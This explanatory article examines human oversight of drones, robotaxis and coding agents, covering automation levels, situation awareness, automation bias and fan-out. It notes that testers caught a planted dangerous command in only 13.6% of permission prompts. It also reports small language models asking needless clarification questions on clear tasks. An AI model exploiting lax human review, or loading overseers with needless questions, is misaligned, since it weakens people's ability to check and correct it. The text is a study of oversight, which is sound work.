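# Human oversight of autonomous agents and the distance between delegation and consequence

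## What does it mean to command a machine from a distance?

Human oversight of autonomous agents means people supervising machines that choose some of their own steps. The supervisor, or overseer, can in principle correct or stop the machine. Delegation means giving the machine a goal or task and letting it make some of the choices about how to do it. Officers and employers have always delegated to other people. Engineers began serious work on delegating to machines in the 1960s and 1970s, when they needed arms and vehicles that could work on the seabed and in space. Today people also delegate to military drones, automated road vehicles and software agents. Software agents are programs built on a language model that take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a command line, a browser or email.

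### Three settings

On 21 February 2010, an American Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for three and a half hours. Its crew sat in a control room in Nevada, 7,000 miles away. The pilot flew with a joystick, watched live video and radioed what he saw to troops on the ground, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The crew mistook the civilian travellers for insurgents on their way to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) recounts that a helicopter strike killed up to 23 of them, though the Predator did not fire.

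On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while pupils were boarding. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This was remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle that still drives itself, rather than remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes it over a data link. Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The problem continued, and in November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened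 a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Claude Code is a software agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a developer's behalf. People who use it spend 20 hours a week with it on average, Anthropic reports. In its original default setting the agent stopped for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Each such request is a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test of how well people read these prompts. Partway through a working session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases,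 or 13.6%. (Only the displayed text was false, so nothing dangerous ran.)

### Supervisory control and the loop

In supervisory control, a person instructs and monitors a machine that carries out the task itself. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did most to develop the idea, defined it more strictly in 1992 as an arrangement in which one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop around the task. The computer closes the loop by measuring the result, comparing it with the target and correcting the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Under direct control, the person makes these corrections by hand. A pilot using a joystick is close to direct control.

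A robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s is a small example of supervisory control. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded the nut's position and entered commands to grip, turn the wrist 180 degrees and pull outwards slightly. If the force on the arm then exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated the turn. Otherwise, the program put the nut in a box. The operator could interrupt at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. Because the fast corrections took place at the arm, a slow data link would have delayed new orders without making the movement unstable, which was an important advantage under the sea and in space.

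The supervisor in such a system plans, gives orders, monitors and intervenes. People usually use "the loop" to describe how much of this work happens before the machine acts. With a human in the loop, each action waits for a person's approval, while a system with a human on the loop acts without waiting, and the person can intervene. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report applied both terms to autonomous weapons and added a category, "out of the loop", for weapons that act with no human involvement.

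Experienced users of Claude Code have moved from being in the loop to being on it. They approve fewer single steps and interrupt more often when something looks unusual, and the longest unsupervised runs exceed forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study by Anthropic. The Austin agent fits neither term well, because the car waited for the agent's reply, but the reply supplied a fact and the software decided to drive on.

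### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known attempt to grade such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale has ten levels. In the form that later authors usually repeat, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
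2. The computer presents a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program settles whether the person hears of it.
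10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Between level 5 and level 6, the overseer moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, which reverses the effect of doing nothing. A distracted overseer holds the machine up at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. From level 8 upward, the overseer may not know there was anything to stop.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. A single scale implies that each increase in automation removes the same amount of human control, and it doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The term "degree of automation" refers to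 both which stages a machine covers and how much authority it has at each.

In Austin the car's sensors acquired the information, and the software selected the action and carried it out. A person in Michigan contributed one piece of analysis by answering whether the signals were active. The car would correctly rate as highly automated on the ten-level scale, but the rating doesn't show that its next move depended on that one-word answer. When a developer answers permission prompts, the agent reads the files, interprets them and proposes a command, and the developer has a veto only at the selection stage. In Uruzgan the stages were divided among people more than among machines. The drone crew gathered and interpreted the pictures, a ground commander relied on their interpretation, and a helicopter crew fired.

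### Situation awareness

Any veto is worth only as much as the overseer's grasp of what is going on. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who gave the term its first formal definition in 1988, divides it into three levels:

- perception of the relevant elements in the surroundings
- comprehension of what they mean for the person's goals
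- projection of what they will do next.

Each level builds on the one below, and the Predator crew's conversation shows how a person can do well at the lowest and still fail. When the convoy halted, the crew counted 18 people getting out and watched them spread what looked like blankets and kneel. The camera operator correctly said that they were praying, but he took this as confirmation that they were the enemy force, and a colleague predicted that they would do "something nefarious". The crew's perception was good, but their comprehension was wrong and their projection followed from it, so a sharper camera would not have corrected the inference.

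Critics object that explanations based on situation awareness can become circular, with an operator's mistake blamed on lost awareness and then used as proof that awareness was lost. This objection applies more strongly to accident reports that infer awareness from the outcome than to experiments that measure it separately, for instance by freezing a simulation and asking the operator what is happening and what will happen next. Automation tends to lower awareness. People who have been monitoring a machine become worse at noticing its failure and taking over, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that AI is harder to understand than earlier automation and that its limits are harder to see.

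### Four kinds of distance

*Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*, an essay by the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes geographical, psychological, causal and temporal distance between a person and an act of force. Geographical and temporal distance apply directly to the supervision of machines. Psychological distance results partly from other things, above all what a person can perceive. Causal distance, the number of steps by others between an order and its effect, tends to grow as the order becomes more general and leaves more of those steps open. For an overseer, it is therefore useful to distinguish distance in space, in time, in what the overseer can perceive, and in how general the command is.

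These kinds of distance vary independently. The Nevada crew were 7,000 miles from the convoy and watched it for hours. The Special Forces commander on the ground was only seven miles from it, but he could not see it and depended on what the crew told him. Distance in time also varies separately from the others. Leveringhaus contrasts the landmine, which may kill someone twenty years after a soldier buried it, with the American nuclear deterrent, where an order can pass down a long chain of command and be carried out within minutes. He also imagines a general who orders an attack on enemy tanks and leaves the fighting to others, but watches it happen and sees the results.

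The remote agent in Michigan was physically far away but close in every respect that matters to the command, because the question was narrow and the effect came at once. A developer at a keyboard is in nearly the opposite position. The agent may be running on the developer's own machine, but the order may be as loose as "fix the failing tests". Most of the work then happens in files the developer never opens, and its effects may appear months later, when customers run the program. A full record often exists, so perceptual distance here seldom comes from a lack of access. The testers who approved the dangerous command, for example, had its text on the screen.

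Nearness does not guarantee good judgement either. Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped school bus in Austin were passenger vehicles, presumably with drivers at the wheel.

### One task, four orders

A command's generality matters most when the machine can fill in what the person left out. Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space and a developer asks a software agent to deal with it.

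| Form of the order | The instruction | What the developer still chooses | What falls to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Delete this one named log file now | The purpose, the means, the file and the moment | Carrying it out |
| Rule | Every night, delete log files older than thirty days | The test that a file must meet, and what happens to it | Applying the test, also to files that do not exist yet |
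| Plan | Study the disk, propose steps and wait | Whether to accept, change or reject each step | Which steps appear on the list, and the details within each |
| Bare goal | Keep the disk from filling up | The outcome, any limits, and when to step in | What is expendable, which tools to use and in what order |

Suppose the disk also holds the only copy of last year's customer records, in a folder called "old backups". Under the exact order, the records are at risk only if the developer names the wrong file. Under the rule, they are safe unless somebody has stored them as log files. Under the plan, "remove old backups" may be the fourth of seven items, and the records survive if the developer stops to ask what that item covers. Under the bare goal, the developer may not learn that the records are gone until somebody needs them.

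Coding tools now offer the last two forms as separate features. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists a plan mode and a goal mode for Claude Code and a goal mode for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also describes a further stage, in which an orchestrating program runs a whole backlog of work continuously and the person steps in only when something fails.

How specific an order is does not determine whether the person is in the loop. A developer can state only a goal and still approve every command, or write a narrow rule and never look at it again. Approving every command gives the developer many chances to object, but they may have little idea where the commands are leading. The developer who wrote the rule understood it completely when writing it, but may have forgotten it by the time it deletes something that matters.

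### Senses of responsibility

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, contributed to it. Moral responsibility means that praise or blame is fitting, which usually requires that the person could have known better and could have acted otherwise. Legal responsibility means that a rule places a duty, a penalty or a debt on someone. It can fall on a company, and in some areas of law it doesn't require moral fault.

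In the Austin case, the NTSB said the Waymo cars had passed buses in violation of Texas law while it was still determining the probable cause. The agent's "No" was clearly one of the causes, but whether the agent deserves blame depends on other facts, such as what the video showed, how long the agent had to answer and what training the company had given.

Responsibility also differs by when it applies. Before an event it is a duty to take care, which a person can neglect without anyone coming to harm, and afterwards it is a matter of blame, punishment or compensation. In Uruzgan the command posts had a duty to analyse the drone crew's reports for the ground commander and to report likely civilian casualties at once. They failed to analyse the reports properly and took 12 hours to report the casualties. The investigation faulted people who had not fired, namely the command posts and the drone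 crew. Four officers, including brigade and battalion commanders, received reprimands, and two junior officers received admonishments. The reprimands were administrative measures, according to the US military's news service, DVIDS (2010), and the general in command asked the Air Force to examine the drone crew's conduct separately.

Leveringhaus argues that distance does not in itself break the laws of war. If an attack distinguishes fighters from civilians, keeps incidental harm in proportion and follows the required precautions, the attacker's distance makes no legal difference. His moral objection is to long or delayed chains of causation, because the person who starts one loses the opportunity to reconsider. He thinks a decision to kill should always leave that opportunity open. Long chains also divide the blame, sometimes into shares so small that nobody has done enough to answer for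 the whole. When the chain includes a machine that made its own choices, some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to be fairly responsible.

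## Why do people lose track of a machine they supervise?

Experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel around 1980 showed that people detect a machine's failures better when they control it by hand than when they watch it run itself. Many others at the time drew the opposite lesson from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, in which operators' errors had played a part. Strauch (2017) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that managers, designers and regulators called for human operators to be removed from such systems.

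### Bainbridge's ironies

Strauch's title refers to an article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used "irony" to mean a result opposite to the one expected. She wrote mainly about control rooms in the process industries, where a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and now also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

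Taking over a machine requires skills that watching it doesn't exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Control skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over after something has already gone wrong, when they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

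Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need time to build an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in at once must decide from a few readings.

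Training can replace some of the lost practice, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators intervene least often. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to human factors engineering itself. They argue that the field's main remedies, which are training, procedures, design and automation, can worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

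### Attention and trust

Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research into vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms can alert operators to problems, but somebody must still notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

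In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew relied on an automatic warning and did not check the position by hand. The warning system failed, and only one person on board survived. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use the crash as an example of operators who do not know the state of their own system.

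The research literature calls this kind of reliance complacency. It grows with the machine's record of success, whereas vigilance declines with time spent on a dull task, so even a fresh and alert overseer can be complacent. The term need not imply blame, because an overseer with several jobs has good reason to look less often at the one that never goes wrong. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley calls the result the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take over.

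Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, a computerised aid diagnosed it and suggested a repair, and participants could check the diagnosis against other readings. At one point the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 21% of participants acted on it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who did had not made the necessary checks. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training tended to check less.

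In their own experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that some of the remaining errors came from people checking too little, some from people discounting a reading that contradicted the aid, and others from people opening the right reading but not taking it in. A rule that forces people to open every reading would therefore prevent only some of these errors. Endsley adds that people often start from an AI system's recommendation and then look for information to test it, which encourages them to find support for it. Their judgement is then no longer an independent check.

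### Understanding and feedback

A person watching a machine can understand it less than someone operating it, even if they watch closely and distrust it. An operator has to predict what each action will do and compare the prediction with the result. An observer can look at the same display without doing either. Psychologists have similarly found that people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. Bainbridge wondered whether an excellent display might even teach operators less about the plant, because they would not have to think about what it showed.

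Automation also changes the information that reaches the overseer. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The controller lets in more liquid to compensate, and the level on the operator's screen stays normal until the inlet valve is fully open. The operator learns of the leak only when the level then starts to drop. A person adjusting the valve by hand would have noticed much earlier that the tank needed more liquid. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gracefully.

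The overseer may not be able to check the machine's decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person could and weighs more factors, the person can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible and pointed out that designers may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision. According to Endsley, systems that learn from data make this harder because an update can change their behaviour after the overseer has got used to it.

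People also get little feedback about their own awareness, and an overseer who doesn't notice their attention drifting has no reason to correct it. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their situation awareness were only very weakly related to objective measurements of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both may be true at different moments, since drivers with less steering to do can look around more but can also let their attention drift.

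### Testing the loss of awareness

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to find out which of these mechanisms mattered most. Their participants made route decisions in a simulated car navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The experiment compared five arrangements:

- the person decided without help
- the system recommended and the person decided
- the system chose, but needed the person's consent
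- the system chose and went ahead unless the person vetoed it
- the system decided alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and their situation awareness had been lower. Partial automation caused less of a problem. Participants had perceived the relevant facts about as well under automation but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. The results fit this explanation, because people whose attention had lapsed would have missed the facts too.

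Kaber and Endsley next compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, and the computer took over or shared different parts of the work. Students eliminated the most boxes when they planned the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out, and did worse when they and the computer generated the strategy together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the fuller account, reports that awareness tended to rise with automation and that performance after a failure hardly depended on it, unlike the simple result of the navigation study.

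### What 18 experiments found together

Single experiments had pointed in different directions, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers expected more automation to help while it worked and do more harm when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

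The researchers measured the pattern with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares three versions of an aid, which makes three pairs. If the more automated version gives better performance in two pairs and worse performance in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. Tau ranges from +1, when the rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers calculated tau for each experiment, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and averaged the results.

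| Measure | Experiments | Overall tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four values are in the direction the researchers expected. They measure how consistent each trend was, not how large, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The result for awareness only just reached statistical significance, and two of the 11 experiments showed awareness rising with automation.

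The drawbacks of automation seemed to increase sharply when an aid went beyond gathering or analysing information and also recommended or chose an action. In medicine, this is the difference between software that only diagnoses an illness and software that also selects the treatment. When the researchers looked only at the six experiments that compared aids on either side of this boundary, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. They suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation in a way that reading a diagnosis does not.

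The figure of −0.90 may be unreliable because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin. One was Manzey and colleagues' comparison of life-support aids, with 56 engineering students. The students had trouble returning to manual control only after working with the most automated aid, which both chose the repair and carried it out. This suggests that the critical step comes later than the meta-analysis puts it. The students also relied too much on the aid at all three degrees of automation, even when it only gave a diagnosis. Leaving the choice of action to people may help them to take over, but it does not protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

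Permission prompts put a developer on the more automated side of the boundary. The developer gives approval after the part of the work that seems to contribute most to understanding, and may also pay less attention to the prompts over time.

### The dispute over expert operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task within hours. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argued that researchers can learn little about complex workplaces from such results. Only four of the experiments used other participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning saw hardly any evidence of the predicted trade-off in those four. They also doubted that engineers can rank real automation by degree. Several airlines had tried to define fixed levels for their pilots and dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot,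 automatic throttle and other functions in many ways.

Their four experiments, however, provide only weak evidence in either direction. Only one, with air traffic controllers, gave a result for manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation with the degree of automation. Another, by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, tested airline pilots in simulated icing conditions. One aid showed whether ice was forming on the wing or the tail, and a more automated aid also recommended a response. Jamieson and Skraaning's table includes only the experiment's result for routine performance, a tau of +1. But Manzey and colleagues report that when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots without any aid, and the loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response. These professionals therefore showed the lumberjack pattern, at least when the advice was wrong.

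Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own test of the lumberjack model, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator carried out procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose as the support became more automated, which contradicts the model. The predicted effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

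Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack model, which is about what happens when the computer support itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the support continued to work. More help from a working system could well improve how a crew handles a faulty valve, so the result does not count against the model. This objection is convincing and greatly limits what the experiment can show.

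Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. Operators had to say which plant readings were important at a given moment, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and its eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. That point is less persuasive, because people judge their own awareness poorly.

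Wickens and colleagues accepted that it is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. The argument has since moved to what "automation failure" means. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of such failures after examining several airline accidents, and other researchers criticised its overlapping definitions. The type of failure affects how to read almost every result above. An aid that goes dead is easy to notice, while one that gives a plausible wrong answer is not, and both differ from a broken valve that a working aid helps to repair. A non-significant difference between a few crews also does not show that there is no difference. Bayesian methods would help by estimating how strongly the data favour the conclusion that there is none.

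Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding the automation and working with it. These accidents show that professionals do fall out of the loop in real work. We can't tell from the count how often this happens, or whether less automation would have been safer, because it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

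The best-supported finding is that people, including professionals, tend to follow wrong advice from an automated aid. There is also good evidence that, in simple tasks, more automation improves routine performance but makes a sudden return to manual control harder. Whether experts lose awareness as automation increases is much less certain, and the nuclear study provides some evidence that good support can keep them informed while the support is working. The point where automation goes from analyzing information to choosing actions is a useful warning for designers, but too few experiments have tested it to treat it as a fixed threshold.

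### Does physical distance add to the effect?

These experiments show that people can lose track of a machine even when they are at its controls. Pilots sit inside the aircraft they supervise, and drivers who are slow to take over from an automated car are inside it too. The experiments varied the automation, not the overseer's distance from the machine, so they cannot measure an effect of physical distance.

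Distance can still make things worse by removing information. A pilot on board feels vibration and changes in motion that a drone pilot has to read from a screen, and a slow data link delays what the drone pilot sees. Physical cues help only if people use them, however. In the icing experiment, the pilots could feel that the aircraft's behaviour contradicted the wrong advice, but many followed it anyway.

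How long an overseer has been following events may matter more than where they are. Bainbridge's operators took time to get a feel for the plant, but a remote assistant who sees a car's surroundings only when the car signals for help has had no such time. A colleague called in from the next room would have the same problem.

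## How many machines can one person oversee?

A remote assistant can look after several cars if each car alerts the assistant only when it needs help. A drone operator can likewise oversee several drones, and a developer several software agents, as long as the machines don't all need attention at once. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can run at the same time.

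### The fan-out model

Two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out the basic model in 2003. A robot left alone tends to do its task less and less well, until its performance drops below the level its user will accept. The time this takes is the neglect time, NT. The user then has to spend some interaction time, IT, getting the robot back on course. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the user's time, and fan-out is 1 divided by that fraction:

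fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, it takes up a fifth of the user's time, so the user can run five. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so a person can drive only one at a time.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. They also imagine a robot that is given instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Its user might spend so long writing the instructions that the gain disappears.

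In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the model with simulated robots. Groups of eight people raced for prize money to find ten targets in a maze, and each person had 18 robots. One type of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and tried to get closer to its goal, and a third planned a path around the obstacles it could sense. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at a time.

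| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

All the robots had the same controls, so the model predicts the same interaction time for each type. The results in both mazes fitted this prediction. Fan-out also depended heavily on the task. The same planning robot reached 5 in one maze and 9 in the other.

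The researchers first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by placing a robot at random and timing it until it got stuck or reached its goal. This gave much longer times than they saw when people were using the robots. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably trust real ones even less.

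Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer when there are more robots, so each extra machine slightly increases the time needed to manage the others.

### Waiting time

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, WT. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The formula becomes:

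fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the example above, 30 seconds of waiting cuts capacity from five machines to three (120/60 + 1). The overseer then spends 90 of every 180 seconds dealing with the three machines and has the other 90 to keep watch. With five machines and no waiting, the overseer would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so even the corrected formula gives an upper limit rather than a recommended number.

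Their experiment had 12 participants, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the plans when targets or threats changed. There were four versions of the display:

- a table of times and tasks
- a graphical timeline
- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes
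- a timeline with drones that armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Each participant used one version in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with thirteen. Time lost because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, while time spent queuing averaged 35 seconds. Adding the waiting times from the busier session to the formula reduced predicted capacity by between 36%, for the version with the veto, and 67%, depending on the display. People who received suggested schedule changes struggled badly because they spent so long improving the future schedule that they missed problems already under way.

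Only three people used each version, so the comparisons between displays are weak. The study also inferred lost awareness from inactivity. If a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, the delay counted as a failure to notice, even if the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it. The method also missed problems that went unnoticed while the operator was busy with something else, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

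### From several drones to a swarm

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier simulation studies and found that one operator could effectively control one to twelve vehicles. The number was four or five when the computer proposed actions and the operator approved them. It rose to eight to twelve in the most automated systems, which the paper linked to letting the computer act unless the operator objected.

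Their table supports another explanation. In the studies with eight and twelve vehicles, the vehicles navigated entirely by themselves, and the operator of twelve missiles still approved mission decisions. Freeing people from navigation may therefore have mattered more than replacing approval with a veto. In other experiments in the comparison, which used up to four drones, operators who had to approve each action performed better and had better situation awareness than those who could only veto it.

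Most of these studies relied on experts to judge whether the operator's performance was acceptable. One that also accounted for missed targets and delays found that two to four drones was the best number, and that performance declined markedly beyond about five. Almost all the studies used identical vehicles, so a mixed fleet might be harder to run.

A swarm avoids some of these limits because the operator commands the group as a whole. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the operator gestures on a touchscreen to show how a group of rovers should spread out. The software turns the gestures into a target distribution and sends it to the rovers, which move until they match it. The operator watches their positions and progress, then sends the next distribution. The swarm counts as one machine for fan-out, and giving the order takes no longer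 for a hundred rovers than for ten. But the operator no longer decides where any particular rover goes.

A swarm can still need several people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five large field experiments for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a mixed swarm of low-cost ground and air vehicles. The team ended up with five roles: a commander who set the objectives but didn't directly command the swarm, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, a health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff. A claim that one person controls a swarm may therefore leave out most of the people who keep it running.

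### Several software agents at once

For a developer with several software agents, neglect time is how long an agent can usefully work alone, and interaction time is how long the developer needs to review the result and give the next instruction. Claude Code's longest unattended runs (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds, which leaves the developer little time to oversee other agents.

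Longer runs increase capacity only if review time grows more slowly than run time. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and the developer takes 5 minutes to review the result. The developer can then run three agents. If a better agent works for an hour and produces six times as much, reviewing it at the same pace takes 30 minutes, and the developer can still run only three. The review may take even longer, because the developer has to recall what they wanted an hour ago. If the developer skims the hour's work in 5 minutes instead, the formula gives a capacity of 13 agents, even though the work is reviewed less carefully.

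*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, shows how much output people may have to review. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This doesn't mean each employee was watching six agents, since an agent can keep working while its user is in a meeting.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates of how long a person would need to read a week's output from their agents. The figure was 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of the output.

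The study calculated these times from the amount of text and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. People may not need to read everything an agent writes on the way to a result. But 250 words per minute is a speed for reading prose, and checking code usually takes longer.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. In the infrastructure group it was 29%. Some employees have set up agents to sort other agents' requests or review their output. This saves attention but adds a step between the employee and the work, and the employee depends on the sorting agent to pick out what matters.

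Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. A drone that waited that long might run out of fuel or fly into danger, but a waiting software agent usually does no harm, so people can start more sessions than they can attend to. The figure therefore shows that employees' attention limits what the agents produce, but not that the employees are overloaded. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business.

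Agents can also use up an overseer's attention by asking unnecessary questions. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small language models one-line tasks such as sending a particular draft. Four of the five models they studied in detail asked for clarification in more than 80% of cases where the request was already clear. Telling the models in the prompt how to behave increased the burden on a simulated overseer, while adjusting their internal activity during a run removed most of it. The task was artificial and the models were far weaker than current coding agents, so these rates may not apply to commercial products. But any needless question ends an agent's neglect time early and adds to the overseer's queue.

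### Where the model fails

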